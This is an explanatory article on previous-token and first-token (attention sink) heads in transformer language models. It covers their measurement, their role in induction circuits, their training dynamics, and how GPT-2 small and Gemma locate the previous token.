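# Previous-token and first-token attention heads in language models: where they sit across layers and model sizes

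## What previous-token and first-token heads are, and how they are measured

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. At each position in a text, it takes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for much of this work, has 144 heads, and Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128. A previous-token head puts most of its attention on the position just before the current one. A first-token head puts a large share of its attention on position 0, the start of the text, regardless of which token is there.

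### Inside one attention head

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several heads, followed by a feed-forward network (often called an "MLP") that works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the model in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each position from which every block takes its input and to which it adds its output. A head in layer 5 can therefore use the output of a head in layer 2. Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so L4H11 is head 11 in layer 4, the fifth layer.

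For each position $i$ a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the value at $j$ is what it takes. The match is a score,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vector. A causal mask then throws out every score with $j > i$, because the model has to learn to predict the next token without access to it. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into attention weights:

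$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The head's output at position $i$ is the sum of $a_{ij} v_j$ over all $j \le i$, and another matrix maps this sum back into the residual stream.

The weights in each row are positive and sum to 1, so a head must assign its full weight even when no key matches well. That weight has the least unwanted effect when it goes to a position with a small value vector, because the head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found unusually small value vectors at the first position of Llama 3 8B.

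Take the sentence "Rain fell on the roof" and suppose that each word is one token. The row for "roof", at position 4, has five weights. With invented scores, the two kinds of head might look like this:

| Position | Token | Previous-token head: score | Weight | First-token head: score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rain | 0 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 1 | fell | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | on | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
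| 3 | the | 4 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 4 | roof | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

Because of the exponential, a score three points higher gives about twenty times the weight. The previous-token head's output at "roof" is therefore close to the value vector of "the", and the first-token head's output is close to that of "Rain". The two heads would be indistinguishable in the row for "fell", since position 0 is both the previous position and the first. In the row for "Rain", the mask leaves a single weight, which has to be 1. These two rows complicate measurement in short texts, where they make up a larger part of the total.

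### How the two kinds came to light

Both patterns were first described in 2019, and some of the early work studied models other than GPT-type language models. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the encoders of translation systems, which have no causal mask, so a head can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. They called a head "positional" if its largest weight falls on one fixed relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always directly adjacent. They then removed heads gradually and found that an English–Russian model could lose 38 of its 48 encoder heads with a drop of only 0.15 in BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Heads with clear positional or syntactic roles were the last to be removed.

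Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words and also attends in both directions. On average across 1,000 Wikipedia passages, four of its 144 heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. In the middle layers, over half of all attention went to [SEP], a separator token with no content, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Clark and colleagues guessed that [SEP] serves as a "no-op", a place for attention when a head's function does not apply. For example, one head linked direct objects to their verbs, but for words other than nouns it attended mostly to [SEP]. From the layer where attention to [SEP] becomes high, gradient measurements showed that small changes in that attention barely altered BERT's outputs, which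 fits this guess.

GPT-2 has no such separator inside a sentence, and its surplus attention went to the first token. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, averaged GPT-2 small's attention over sentences from Wikipedia and found 57% of it on the first token, with some heads above 97%. They called this "null attention" and excluded it from the rest of their analysis as uninformative. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), from two months earlier, reports the same observation as a "null pattern", along with a previous-token head at L2H2. Xiao and colleagues later introduced the current term, "attention sink", according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*. The term covers any position that receives much attention although its content is of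 little use, which in GPT-type models is usually position 0.

Vig and Belinkov also came across a trap for anyone who sorts heads by what they attend to. L4H11 attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. It nevertheless had the best match with grammatical relations of any head in the model, at 0.42, simply because neighbouring tokens in their corpus stood in such a relation 42% of the time. A classification therefore needs several candidate patterns side by side. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, screens every head for six, of which four are neither previous-token nor first-token:

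- Self heads attend to the current position.
- Local heads attend to the near neighbourhood, which Xu takes as the positions two to five steps back.
- Duplicate-token heads attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Induction heads attend to the token that followed that earlier occurrence.

Subword-joining heads are another family, which Xu's screen leaves out. They attend from one piece of a split word to the pieces before it, which is part of "detokenization", the subject of *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025). They are easy to confuse with previous-token heads because the preceding piece of a word is always the previous token.

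### Three measures and one awkward head

The simplest measure is mean attention to the target. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\bar a_{\text{prev}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} a_{i,i-1}, \qquad \bar a_{\text{first}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} a_{i,0}.$$

The 90% rule of Voita and colleagues ignores the size of the weights and asks only where the largest one falls. For the previous token it is

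$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j a_{ij} = i-1\big] \ge 0.9,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The third measure, the sink rate of Gu and colleagues, describes a whole model. It is the share of heads whose mean attention to position 0 exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{Sink}^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \mathbf{1}\big[\bar a_{\text{first}}^{(l,h)} > \epsilon\big],$$

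for $L$ layers of $H$ heads each. (Xu works with a selectivity ratio instead, the attention to the target divided by the attention to an average other position.)

These can disagree about the same head. Imagine one that from position 2 onwards always puts 0.45 on the previous token, 0.35 on position 0 and the remaining 0.20 elsewhere. At position 1, where the two targets coincide, it puts 0.80 on position 0. The results for a text of 64 tokens and for one of five are as follows:

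| Measure | 64 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attention to the previous token | 0.46, under half | 0.54, over half |
| 90% rule | passes (100%) | passes (100%) |
| Mean attention to position 0 | 0.37: a sink at $\epsilon$ = 0.3, none at 0.5 | 0.57: a sink at 0.3 and at 0.5, none at 0.8 |

So on the longer text this head is positional by the 90% rule and counts as an attention sink at the usual threshold, but its 0.45 is below the half that Clark and colleagues reported for their four heads. If the 0.45 and the 0.35 were swapped, it would fail the 90% rule. The translation models of Voita and colleagues had no positional heads this ambiguous, since the average largest weight exceeded 0.8 for every one.

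Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, and more steeply at strict thresholds. They see no principled way to choose the threshold $\epsilon$, but settled on 0.3 because it is fairly strict but not very sensitive to length. They advise using a fixed length, such as 64 tokens, for any comparison. Barbero and colleagues also use 0.3 by default but switch to 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 models, so percentages from the two settings are not directly comparable. Comparisons within one setting seem more reliable. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports the same experiments at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the overall trends agree.

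Calling a head a sink if every row has its largest weight on position 0 avoids the threshold but works badly for models in the middle of training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), this rule failed to exclude heads that were becoming sinks but did not yet have their largest weights there. The replacement test compares two checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different moments of training) and discards a head if its attention to position 0 has risen in every row.

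### The first position and the BOS token

Many models, including Llama and Mistral, put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every text, while Pythia and Qwen models do not. Papers often use "first position" and "BOS token" interchangeably, but the distinction matters when the BOS token is removed and an ordinary word moves into position 0.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, ran this test without a BOS token on several models at $\epsilon$ = 0.3. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sink rate fell from 93.69% to 89.40%. Almost all of the drop was in the first two layers, and from layer 2 upwards the rate barely changed (95.39% to 95.35%). In Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 87.45% to 1.87%, so someone who tested only without a BOS token would conclude that Mistral has almost no first-token heads. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to training.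 Mistral uses a sliding window, which stops later tokens from attending directly to the start of the text, and they argue that it therefore never developed a sink tied to the position itself. That is plausible, but the two model families differ in many ways, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of the window.

The reverse test keeps the BOS token but moves it. In Llama 3 8B, according to *House of Cards* (2024), the token becomes an attention sink even in the middle or at the end of the text. An ordinary word at position 0 can also become a sink, as in the results without BOS. Either the BOS token or position 0 can therefore produce a sink in this model, and the usual test text combines the two by starting with BOS.

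Researchers often fill the rest of the test text with random tokens, because natural language can make different families of head look alike, as it did with L4H11. For GPT-2 small, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) uses 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, so that only a head that responds to the repetition itself will pick out the earlier copy. Xu's induction test similarly places a repeated pair among filler in sequences of 256 tokens. Such text cannot reveal heads that are triggered by real words or phrases.

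Gu and colleagues measured how far the choice of text moves the sink rate:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

Meaningless text produced somewhat fewer sinks, though one might expect more if heads fall back on position 0 when they find nothing relevant. The zeros in the last column are easier to explain. Mistral and Llama encode position by rotating queries and keys according to distance, and add nothing about position to the token vectors. When all tokens are identical, their residual streams are too, so nothing distinguishes position 0. Gu and colleagues prove this for rotary and several related encodings. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position at the input, so identical tokens have different residual streams.

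### Ablation and its control

An attention pattern shows where a head takes its information from, but not whether the model needs that information. To find out, researchers ablate the head by setting its output to zero, then run the model again and record what it does worse.

Removing a single head's output is easy to get wrong in code. An attention block places its heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by one output matrix, which mixes them. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, which removed part of every head's output. Huang compared it with the correct version on GPT-2 small, in a task where the model sees four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two versions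 were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

Accuracy can also mislead. GPT-2 small solved 99.5% of the copying problems, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing an answer. It solved none of the arithmetic problems that Huang used for comparison, so its accuracy there could not fall. The log-probability of the correct answer changes in both cases.

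Even a clear drop may only mean that removing any heads from those layers harms the model. As a matched-random control, researchers therefore ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Xu adds an upper bound by removing all heads in those layers. Huang picked the five most damaging heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. The log-probability fell by 0.412 nats (units of natural logarithm) per head on average, against 0.051 for 1,000 random draws from the same layers, so these heads clearly matter. It is doubtful whether they matter for copying in particular, because removing them also hurt arithmetic, and the difference between the two tasks was not reliably distinguishable from the difference for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). Huang adds that setting a head's output to zero gives later layers an unnatural value they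 never received in training, which may cause some of the damage. Some researchers substitute the head's average output instead.

Layer-matched random controls can fail when the group of heads being tested is large. In a GPT-Neo experiment in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating random groups from the same layers destroyed 97.1% of the capability under test, so ablating the chosen heads could hardly do more damage. In Pythia 2.8B, the tested group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads and made up the majority in 17 layers, which left too few other heads in those layers for a separate control. The same problem affects first-token heads in Llama 3.1 8B, where more than 90% of heads pass the 0.3 threshold and no layer-matched control can exist for all of them at once.

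## Two-layer models: what a previous-token head is for

A model with two attention layers and no MLPs has so few parts that researchers can trace information from one head to the next. The best-understood role of a previous-token head in such a model is to supply information that an induction head uses to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the pair as a circuit that continues repeated patterns by predicting B after A B ... A.

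### The induction circuit

Take the text "Yesterday Mina Okafor rang and Mina", again with one token per word. "Okafor" is a good guess for the next word. In layer 0, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token into the position after it, and in layer 1 an induction head at the last "Mina" compares its query with those copies:

| Position | Token | Copied in by layer 0 | Match with the query "Mina" in layer 1 |
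|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yesterday | Yesterday | no |
| 1 | Mina | Yesterday | no |
| 2 | Okafor | Mina | yes |
| 3 | rang | Okafor | no |
| 4 | and | rang | no |
| 5 | Mina | and | no |

The residual stream at position 2 now encodes both its own token, "Okafor", and the previous token, "Mina", which was copied there. The induction head forms its key from the copied token and its value from the position's own token. When "Mina" appears again, the head attends to position 2 because "Mina" came just before it, and the head's output makes "Okafor" more likely. The position of the first "Mina" does not match, because the token copied there is "Yesterday".

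A single attention layer cannot do this. At the input, the residual stream at position $j$ holds only the token $x_j$ and perhaps its position, so a layer-0 score has the form

$$s_{ij} = f(x_i, x_j, i, j),$$

while an induction head needs a score that is high when $x_{j-1} = x_i$. The key for "Okafor" would be the same if the word before it were "Peter". The last "Mina" could attend to the first one instead, but the causal mask keeps position 1 from receiving anything from position 2, so the value there contains nothing about "Okafor". A rule based on distance fails too, because the gap between repeats varies.

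This argument applies only to attention. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, points out that one layer can be enough if it gathers most of the context into a single position and the MLP finds the match there. This takes a much wider residual stream. To copy sequences of 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed a width of 128, while 16 was enough for two layers.

Experiments on trained language models suggest that induction heads need a second layer. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, this drop grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed over the same period. Their one-layer model formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning. In small attention-only models, ablations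 indicated that induction heads were responsible for almost all of the in-context learning.

### How much the simple account explains

The attention patterns fit this account, but they cannot show whether the induction heads also depend on something else. Causal scrubbing tests for this. It replaces the input to every part of the computation that the account treats as irrelevant with input from a different text, and measures how much worse the model predicts. If the account is complete, the loss should stay the same.

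One such test used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers picked L0H0 as the previous-token head by looking at the attention patterns of the layer-0 heads on a short piece of web text. L0H0 mostly attended to the previous token, but sometimes to the current one (at "to", for example), and from "Barcelona" it put substantial weight on the begin token, this model's BOS. The two induction heads, L1H5 and L1H6, often attended to the first position when the current token had not occurred before.

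Each test text ends in a token after which induction usually helps more than word-pair frequencies do. The model's loss on these texts was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. The difference of 0.053 is the heads' contribution, and an account's score is the share of this difference that it recovers.

The simple account makes three claims about an induction head: its query comes only from the current token, its key only from L0H0's copy of the previous token, and its value only from the token at the attended position. The researchers tested these separately and together, then loosened the account step by step:

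| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the other layer-0 heads, with attention patterns from a different text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys may use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Treats L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5 as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Allows for exceptions in L0H0's pattern | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

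The simple account leaves the loss at about 0.194, well above the original 0.160. Its previous-token part is fairly accurate, since L0H0's copy alone recovers 79% on the key side. It is less accurate for the queries. L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5 often attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it, which alters the residual stream at that position in a predictable way, and the induction heads seem to have adapted to the altered version. The gain from the last three tokens suggests that the induction heads also match longer sequences, so that X A B ... X A triggers them more strongly than A B ... A.

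L0H0 does not always follow its rule either. In "I've", where the apostrophe is two tokens, "ve" attends past both to "I". After the word "a", the head tends to attend two positions back, and at a full stop it often gives the current token more weight than usual. Crudely sorting positions into typical and atypical was enough for the last three points in the table.

These percentages come from one small model and a selected set of tokens. They can also be higher for a vaguer explanation. An intermediate version that left L0H0 and the three current-token heads untouched recovered 91%, more than the final version, but specified less about how those heads work.

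### What the BOS token can add to an induction head

L1H5 and L1H6 attend to the first position when they find no match. This fits the "no-op" reading, in which surplus attention goes where it does the least harm. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention to BOS could also improve the prediction.

They used artificial sequences in which the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens, with probabilities that change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to estimate them from the current sequence. An induction head with sharp attention does this by counting. It attends equally to every position that followed an earlier occurrence of the current $k$-token context, and predicts each token in proportion to how often it appeared there. These estimates are unreliable when there are only a few matches, and they give zero probability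 to any token that has not yet followed the context.

D'Angelo and colleagues wrote down the weights of a two-layer model that avoids the problem. Layer 0 has $k$ heads, which copy in the tokens from one, two and up to $k$ steps back, so the first is an ordinary previous-token head. The single head in layer 1 gives each full match a score of $k\beta$, where $\beta$ sets how sharp the matching is, and gives BOS a constant score $\kappa$ regardless of the text. The BOS vector has the value $1/|V|$ for each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary, so attention to it adds the same small amount to every candidate. With $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha|V|)$ and very large $\beta$, the predicted probability of token $m$ is

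$$p(m) = \frac{N(m) + \alpha}{N + \alpha|V|},$$

where $N$ is the number of matches and $N(m)$ the number followed by $m$. This is additive smoothing, a standard technique in older language models, which acts as if every token had already followed the context $\alpha$ extra times. The extra occurrences are called pseudo-counts.

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, $\alpha$ is 1, and the current context has occurred three times, twice before C and once before D. Counting alone gives C a probability of 2/3, D 1/3 and the other three tokens 0. With BOS, C gets 3/8, D 2/8 and the others 1/8 each, and the head puts 5/8 of its attention on BOS. After 45 matches it would put only 1/10 there. With no matches it would put all its attention on BOS and predict all five tokens equally. The same head could therefore fall above or below the usual sink threshold of 0.3, depending on how repetitive the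 text is.

Trained models behaved in much the same way. With $k = 2$, five tokens and independent probabilities for each context, models with a BOS token came close to the best possible predictor, and their layer-1 head divided its attention between exact matches and BOS. Models without BOS spread attention over partial matches instead, a different kind of smoothing. In a second task, contexts with the same most recent token had related probabilities, so partial matches were informative. The trained models used them even when BOS was available. In this task too, the layer-0 heads copied from one and two steps back, including in a standard transformer with an MLP.

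It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the BOS vector at its neutral value, so the model did not have to learn it. The small value vectors at the first position of Llama 3 8B look more like a no-op than a stored uniform prediction. Even so, attention to a near-zero value scales down whatever the head copies from elsewhere, which would weaken the head's effect on the prediction when matches are few.

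### In what order training builds the circuit

The previous-token head and the induction head depend on each other, which raises the question of how training gets started. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this in two-layer attention-only models in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. Labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model could find the answer only in the context. A previous-token head helps by copying each character into the position of its label.

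Accuracy first stalled at about 50%, when the model was guessing between the two labels in context, and then rose abruptly to 99.99%. The trained model had three previous-token heads in layer 0, any one of which was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The induction heads were also partly redundant, since accuracy was still about 98% without the strongest one. Singh and colleagues warn that ablating one head at a time can therefore make a useful head seem unimportant. They also note that copying from a label into the next position did not reliably develop, because the task never required it. Their previous-token heads may therefore attend to the previous token only at positions where doing so helps with the task.

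To find out what delays the circuit, they fixed some of its steps at their ideal values from the beginning of training, which they call clamping, and let the model learn the rest:

| Supplied from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | similar plateau and drop |
| Complete layer-0 step, attention and copying | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
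| Copying of the label to the output | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Layer-0 step and copying of the label | nearly smooth decline |
| Layer-0 step and matching in layer 1 | smooth decline |

Previous-token attention alone was evidently not the main obstacle. Singh and colleagues conclude that the layer-0 step, the matching in layer 1, and the copying of the label to the output all depend on each other.

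In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived an order for these parts in a simplified model. They first trained an ordinary attention-only transformer with one head in each of its two layers. In the first layer, the learned match between positions was strongest one step off the diagonal, so each position attended to the one before it. They then built a stripped-down version for a similar task with $N$ item–label pairs. If its weights start at zero, they can vary along only 19 directions, and only three of these grew large in training. The first controls attention from a label to the item before it, the second controls the matching in layer 1, and the third controls the output of the label found there.

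With only these three free to change, Muşat and colleagues prove that they always pass a strength of 1/2 in the same order:

1. The output step comes first, after a time proportional to $N$. Before any training, attention spreads evenly, so the model has an average of everything in the context to work with. That average contains the correct label, and passing it on already beats predicting nothing.
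2. Matching comes second, after a time proportional to $N^2$. Even attention in layer 0 already carries a trace of each item into its label. If the second pair stands at positions 2 and 3, its item makes up a quarter of the average at position 3 but only a sixth at position 5, where the next label stands. Layer 1 can learn from this difference, though slowly because the signal is weak.
3. Previous-token attention comes last, also on a scale of $N^2$. Once the other two parts exist, sharpening the trace pays off at once, and this final step goes quickly.

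Doubling the number of pairs should therefore roughly quadruple the time, and the measured times approached this quadratic curve. The proof also assumes that the inputs do not overlap and that the question always concerns the last pair, conditions that are far from those of ordinary text.

Ready-made previous-token attention helped little in the clamping experiments, although in the stripped-down model it would speed up matching by strengthening the weak signal from which layer 1 learns to match. Copying may explain the difference. The stripped-down model has no value matrix, so a head that attends to an item automatically copies it. The heads in Singh and colleagues' experiments also had to learn to copy, and supplying that step as well shortened the drop.

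### When the architecture supplies the previous token

Clamping supplies the previous token for the sake of an experiment, but a model can also have this built in. Olsson and colleagues tried this with "smeared keys", in which each head $h$ mixes the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha_h)\,k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha_h)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha_h$ is a single trainable number, which $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha_h)$ is close to 0, the head finds a position by the token before it but still takes its value from the token itself. This lets the head perform the second half of the induction circuit without a previous-token head.

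One-layer models with smeared keys acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual. This supports the idea that ordinary models need the previous-token head to get the right information into the keys. However, an in-context learning score cannot show whether the deeper models still formed previous-token heads, perhaps for other purposes.

More recent designs give the model a few preceding tokens through a short convolution, a weighted sum over neighbouring positions. Allen-Zhu calls his version a Canon layer. In its usual form, it adds to the vector $h_t$ at position $t$ a sum over the current position and the three before it,

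$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{r=0}^{3} w_r \odot h_{t-r},$$

with a separate learned weight for each coordinate ($\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate). The layer can stand before the attention block, before or inside the MLP, or directly after the projections to queries, keys and values, where it works much like a more flexible smeared key. His motivation is the induction circuit itself: he considers it wasteful to use attention over the whole text just to pass information to the next token.

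In the copying test with 500 tokens, one layer with Canon reached 100% at width 16, as did two ordinary layers. Canon layers also helped deeper models on a task that required following a chain of links through the context. With rotary position encoding, these models scored close to zero at four links, while the same models with Canon layers exceeded 50% at eight.

The gains persist in models of realistic size. In a sequel in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained Llama-type models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens. Canon layers raised the average over 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and the 8B model needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The Canon models also applied rotary encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so these results reflect both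 changes. Their good performance with so little rotary encoding fits Allen-Zhu's view that Canon layers take over some of the short-range work of position encoding, which would naturally include previous-token attention.

These results, too, are about performance, so they don't show whether previous-token heads become rarer. Settling that would require counting the heads in matched models with and without the convolution. According to Allen-Zhu, two large open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), already apply short convolutions to their keys.

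A model with only a fixed convolution might still use some previous-token heads for exceptions, because a convolution has the same weights for every text. In the scrubbed model, for example, L0H0 skipped the apostrophe in "I've" and attended to "I". *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (2026) treats short convolutions, Canon layers and short-window attention as alternatives for the same role, and favours short-window attention because its mixing can adapt to the content.

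## GPT-2 small and Gemma: how a head finds the previous token, and in which layers

A previous-token head must give its highest attention score to the token one step back, whatever the words are, so it depends on how the model represents position. GPT-2 small uses learned position vectors, while Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, uses rotary encoding. In GPT-2 small, the clearest previous-token heads are in layers 1 to 4 of 12, and the sharpest of them seems to use the output of the others. In Gemma 7B, a head in layer 0 attends to the previous token without using the output of any earlier heads.

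### L2H2 and L4H11 in GPT-2 small

The two best-known examples come from work on a single grammatical task. *Interpretability in the Wild* traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Ruth and Paul went to the station, Paul gave a ticket to". The right answer is "Ruth", the name that has occurred only once. The paper measures performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other one, both taken before the softmax. This difference averages 3.56.

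The researchers worked backwards from the answer with a method they call path patching. They took one head's output from a run on a sentence with unrelated names, let it affect the original run only along a chosen route, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. At the second "Paul", induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "Paul". Patching the keys at "went" identified two heads, L2H2 and L4H11, which copy "Paul" into that position as in the two-layer models. Patching the induction heads' queries had no significant effect. Unusually, the induction heads' output here carries the information that "Paul" is a repeat, which later heads use to skip "Paul" and copy "Ruth".

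To check whether each head was necessary, the researchers isolated a circuit of 26 heads by replacing the output of everything else with averages, and then removed heads from the circuit too:

| Circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Intact | 2.62 |
| Without L2H2 | 2.28 |
| Without L4H11 | 1.75 |
| Without both | 1.31 |

L4H11 is the more important of the two heads, and removing both cuts the circuit's score in half. The main result for the intact circuit is about 3.10, so small differences in this table mean little. On random tokens, the two heads also have the highest average attention to the previous token of all 144 heads, so their behaviour is not specific to names.

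How many other heads belong with them depends heavily on the definition. One analysis of GPT-2 small averaged each head's attention at each distance, and in 69 heads the largest average was at distance 1. That count is generous because a head can qualify with most of its attention on position 0 and only a little on the previous token. Position 0 is at a different distance from every token, so attention to it is spread thinly over all the averages. GPT-2 small has many heads that favour the first position.

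The same analysis ranked heads by how far their average attention at the top distance exceeded that at the second. It reported that L3H3 attends to the previous token about twice as much as to everything else combined, and L4H11 about a hundred times as much. Since the ranking compares only two distances, it seems safer to read these figures as the lead over the second-ranked distance. L4H11 is far ahead of the other heads on either reading. The other strong previous-token heads in the first layers are L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7.

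### What happens when the position vectors are blurred

These heads presumably find the previous token by matching the current position vector with the one before it. GPT-2 small has 1,024 position vectors, which form a helix when plotted along their three main directions. Neighbouring positions lie close together on this helix.

The explanation fails a test in which all positions in each block of five, ten or twenty were given the block's average vector. GPT-2's output barely changed, and performance began to break down only with blocks of about 50 to 100. With blocks of ten, the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 stayed almost the same. In a quick look at the other heads, L0H4 and L0H7 showed a clear effect, which makes sense because no earlier head can have added anything to the input of layer 0.

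The causal mask can supply the missing information. Suppose positions 0 to 9 share vector A, positions 10 to 19 share vector B, and a head in layer 0 attends evenly to every position it can reach. At position 10, 10/11 of its attention goes to A and 1/11 to B. At position 11 the shares are 10/12 and 2/12, and by position 19 they are equal. The head's output therefore makes the residual streams at positions 10 to 19 differ, even though they all started as B.

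To see how much position information the later layers receive, the analysis fed GPT-2 a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the mean from the residual stream. Any remaining variation must come from position. The resulting vectors, which the early previous-token heads appear to use, were almost the same whichever token was repeated. They formed a helix in nearly the same directions as the input vectors, but followed a different path.

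### A slope and a penalty

L2H2 does not simply give its highest score to the previous position. Around the current token, its scores rise towards later positions and would go on rising into the future, but the mask removes everything after the current token. The current token would then come first, except that the head gives low scores to tokens that match it. This leaves the previous token on top. With invented numbers, where the score rises by 1 per position and the current token loses 5:

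| Position | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Three back | 7 | 0.08 |
| Two back | 8 | 0.23 |
| Previous | 9 | 0.62 |
| Current | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0.01 |
| Next | 11 | masked |

The remaining 0.05 or so goes to earlier positions. In the actual patterns of L2H2 and L3H3, attention is also spread over several positions, with the most on the previous token.

Aiming along the circle is more robust than aiming straight at the target, because the score curve is almost flat around its peak. If neighbouring positions are 0.1 radians apart on the circle, a head aimed at one of them gives it a score of cos 0 = 1 and its neighbours cos 0.1 = 0.995, a difference of 0.005. For a head aimed along the circle, the scores differ by about sin 0.1 = 0.100 from one position to the next, twenty times as much. The words themselves also affect the scores, and their effects could easily outweigh a difference of 0.005.

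When a word occurs twice in a row, as in "had had", the previous token matches the current one, so the penalty lowers the previous token's score too. Even L4H11 has trouble with such repeats.

L4H11 otherwise differs in its scores, which have a ridge at the previous token and no dip at the current one. The proposed explanation is that it combines the signals of the six earlier heads, which have already copied information from each token to the next. This is supported by a test that blurred the position information in the residual stream in blocks of ten, this time partway through the model. Blurring it just before L2H2 badly damaged that head's pattern, but blurring it just before L4H11 had little effect.

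Another experiment left the position vectors unchanged and stopped every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's pattern, so the head needs something that earlier attention provides. What it needs is less clear, because the intervention affects both the evenly attending heads and the earlier previous-token heads. Cutting the connections from the six heads to L4H11 one at a time would be a more direct test.

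Other heads also supply the previous-token information that L4H11 provides. In a prompt that GPT-2 normally continued with "turtle" (99%), redirecting L4H11's attention made the model favour "pirate" (65%, against 26% for "turtle"), but only when the head's output was also doubled. At normal strength the change had little effect, presumably because later heads could still use the earlier previous-token heads. The two-layer models had the same kind of redundancy.

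### Rotary encoding and the previous token

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) puts distance directly into the scores. In Gemma 7B, each head's query and key have 256 numbers, which RoPE treats as 128 pairs. Each pair is an arrow in a plane, and RoPE turns it by an angle proportional to its position in the text. Pair $k$ turns by

$$g_k = 10000^{-2(k-1)/256}$$

radians per token. The first pair turns by a full radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the last by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. When the head multiplies a query by a key, only the difference between their turns counts, so the effect of RoPE on the score depends on the distance between them.

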